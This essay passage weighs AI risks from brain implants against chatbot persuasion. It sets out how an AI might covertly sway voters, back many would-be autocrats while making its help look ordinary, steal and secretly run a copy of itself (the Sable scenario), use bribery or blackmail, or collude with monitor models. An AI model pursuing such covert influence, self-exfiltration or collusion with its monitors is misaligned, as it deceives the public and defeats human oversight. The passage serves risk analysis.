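This is too pessimistic if AI also shortens the trials, for example by choosing better experiments or finding early signs that a treatment works. A government that didn't care about its subjects' safety could also skip much of the waiting. AI will probably speed up reading the brain more than changing it, because researchers can improve a decoder with recordings they already have.

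In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) describes a similar dispute about science in general. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think a superintelligent AI would run advanced simulations, extract far more from existing data and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus agrees that this could speed up research a great deal but thinks the most ambitious inventions might still be difficult. The speed of research affects how much warning people would get of brain control. If useful devices take decades and thousands of volunteers to develop, outsiders will have plenty of time to notice.

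### Influencing many people slightly or a few completely

Partial influence might be enough to give an AI power over people if it could reach enough of them. If a chatbot with 100 million users got one in 200 of them to make a different decision, such as voting for another candidate, it would change the decisions of 500,000 people. An attacker who completely controlled 30 people through their implants would control roughly as many people as Neuralink reports having as participants, and no implant gives nearly that much control.

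chatbot: 100,000,000 × 1/200 = 500,000 people

implants: 30 × 1 = 30 people

The chatbot would affect more people even if it changed the mind of only one user in a million. A rate of one in 200 may be plausible, because the most persuasive models tested in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The effect is likely to be much smaller outside an experiment.

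Half a million changed votes would make no difference in most national elections, but they could easily decide a close one. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the American presidency, by 537 votes. But a rival chatbot might be pushing voters the other way. A chatbot that favoured one candidate with everyone would also be fairly easy to catch, because journalists and researchers could ask it the same questions as voters. It would be much harder to catch if it tried to influence only a few thousand people.

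The number of people an attacker can influence matters less if one of them is powerful. Complete control of a president would give the attacker more power than a slight influence on millions of voters. But people with experimental implants are mostly severely paralysed, and an attacker can't choose who has one. A president is far more likely to use a chatbot, or to have an adviser who does, than to have an implant.

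*Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that an AI could find ambitious people and help them gain power, as Lenin and Hitler did without such help. The AI could back many of them at once and drop those who made no progress. It might also win over the head of an AI company whose products already reach almost a billion people. The essay also discusses the objection that many others are competing for power and will resist anyone who starts to gain too much.

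Backing many people has advantages and dangers. If each of 100 candidates had a 1% chance of taking power, and the chances were independent, then the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

But if each also had a 5% chance of exposing the scheme, the chance of at least one exposure would be over 99%. An AI would therefore have to recover from being found out, or make its help look so ordinary that exposure did little harm. The second seems more plausible, since a politician taking advice from a chatbot would cause little scandal. The AI could do all of this through conversation, without any other access to the brain.

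### An AI acting for itself

An AI that pursued its own goals would need computers to run on, and people or machines to act for it. In Kraus's retelling of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, runs it in secret, gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic, all without needing a brain implant.

Simpler methods could give an AI most of what a brain implant might provide. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which all of his supposed colleagues were computer-generated fakes. The criminals didn't have to alter his desires, because he wanted to do his job and believed that he was doing it. An AI could also pay people. One contributor to *My brush with superhuman persuasion* concludes that bribery and blackmail work better than argument, because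 the target doesn't have to believe that the act is right. To get a file that an engineer can open, an AI could try to steal the engineer's password without influencing him.

An AI that wanted to control people through brain devices would also need someone to implant them. If it could get thousands of surgeons to operate on healthy people, and get those people to agree, it would already have most of the power it wanted the implants for. It could instead break into devices that people already have, but there are few of those, and tampering with the most common kind could make patients ill but would not make them obey.

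This could change if millions of healthy people chose to get implants that both record and stimulate. An attack on one company might then reach all of them through a software update. The attacker would still have to know what stimulation to give each person, but it would have millions of brains to learn on. Demand for such implants will depend on what they offer, and healthy people can already type and talk without them.

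Kraus argues more generally that intelligence is not the same as power. Companies can protect their models from theft, laboratories can tighten their security, and cheaper AI systems can watch a more capable one for signs of plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody knows how to make the cheaper systems reliably side with humans, so they might cooperate with the AI they are meant to watch. The dispute is mainly about controlling AI systems, so better protection for human brains would do little to settle it.

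### A government or company that already has power over people

A government can get access to its prisoners' brains more easily than an AI could, and an employer can make wearing a headset a condition of the job. Either would be using AI as a tool, so the AI would not need goals of its own.

AI mostly adds cheap labour. If one trained analyst can follow recordings from 20 people, a prison with 10,000 inmates would need 500 analysts on every shift. Software could do the same work with a few supervisors. It could also compare each prisoner's recordings with what he said and did, and keep adjusting its model of him. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that employers, insurers or states might press people to accept such monitoring in the name of safety or productivity until it seemed normal. It also predicts that military and intelligence agencies will be interested in using these methods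 to interrogate people and forecast their behaviour.

Dictators and employers might screen people with brain recordings even if the results were often wrong. A test for disloyalty that mostly flagged loyal people would be useless to a fair court, but a dictator might be willing to punish ten innocent officials to remove one plotter. An employer with plenty of applicants might turn away anyone whose recordings looked suspicious. Neither would need to change what anyone thinks, because they could remove or reject the people they distrusted.

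Even so, brain recordings would probably add little to what these organisations can already learn. A government can have AI read its officials' messages, follow their phones and listen to their calls. A text in which a general arranges to meet the opposition is much better evidence of a plot than an unusual EEG. *Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that such surveillance would help future dictators with the old problem that the people who carry out their orders have their own interests.

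The most worrying use of brain devices would combine captivity, surgery and a constantly adjusted reward. Rats with electrodes in a reward pathway have followed routes that an operator chose, and a few people with similar implants have stimulated themselves compulsively. A state could implant electrodes in prisoners and have an AI give each one pleasure when he obeyed and withhold it when he refused. The AI could learn from each prisoner's brain activity which rewards worked best. No known law of physics prevents this, and the AI would not need to read prisoners' beliefs or alter them directly.

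Nobody has shown that a government could control a prisoner by stimulating his brain. He would know what was happening to him, and he might pretend to obey or come to care only about the next pulse. Either would make him a poor soldier or engineer. He might also stop obeying once the device was switched off. A government that only wanted him to follow orders inside the prison could get much the same result by controlling his food and threatening his family.
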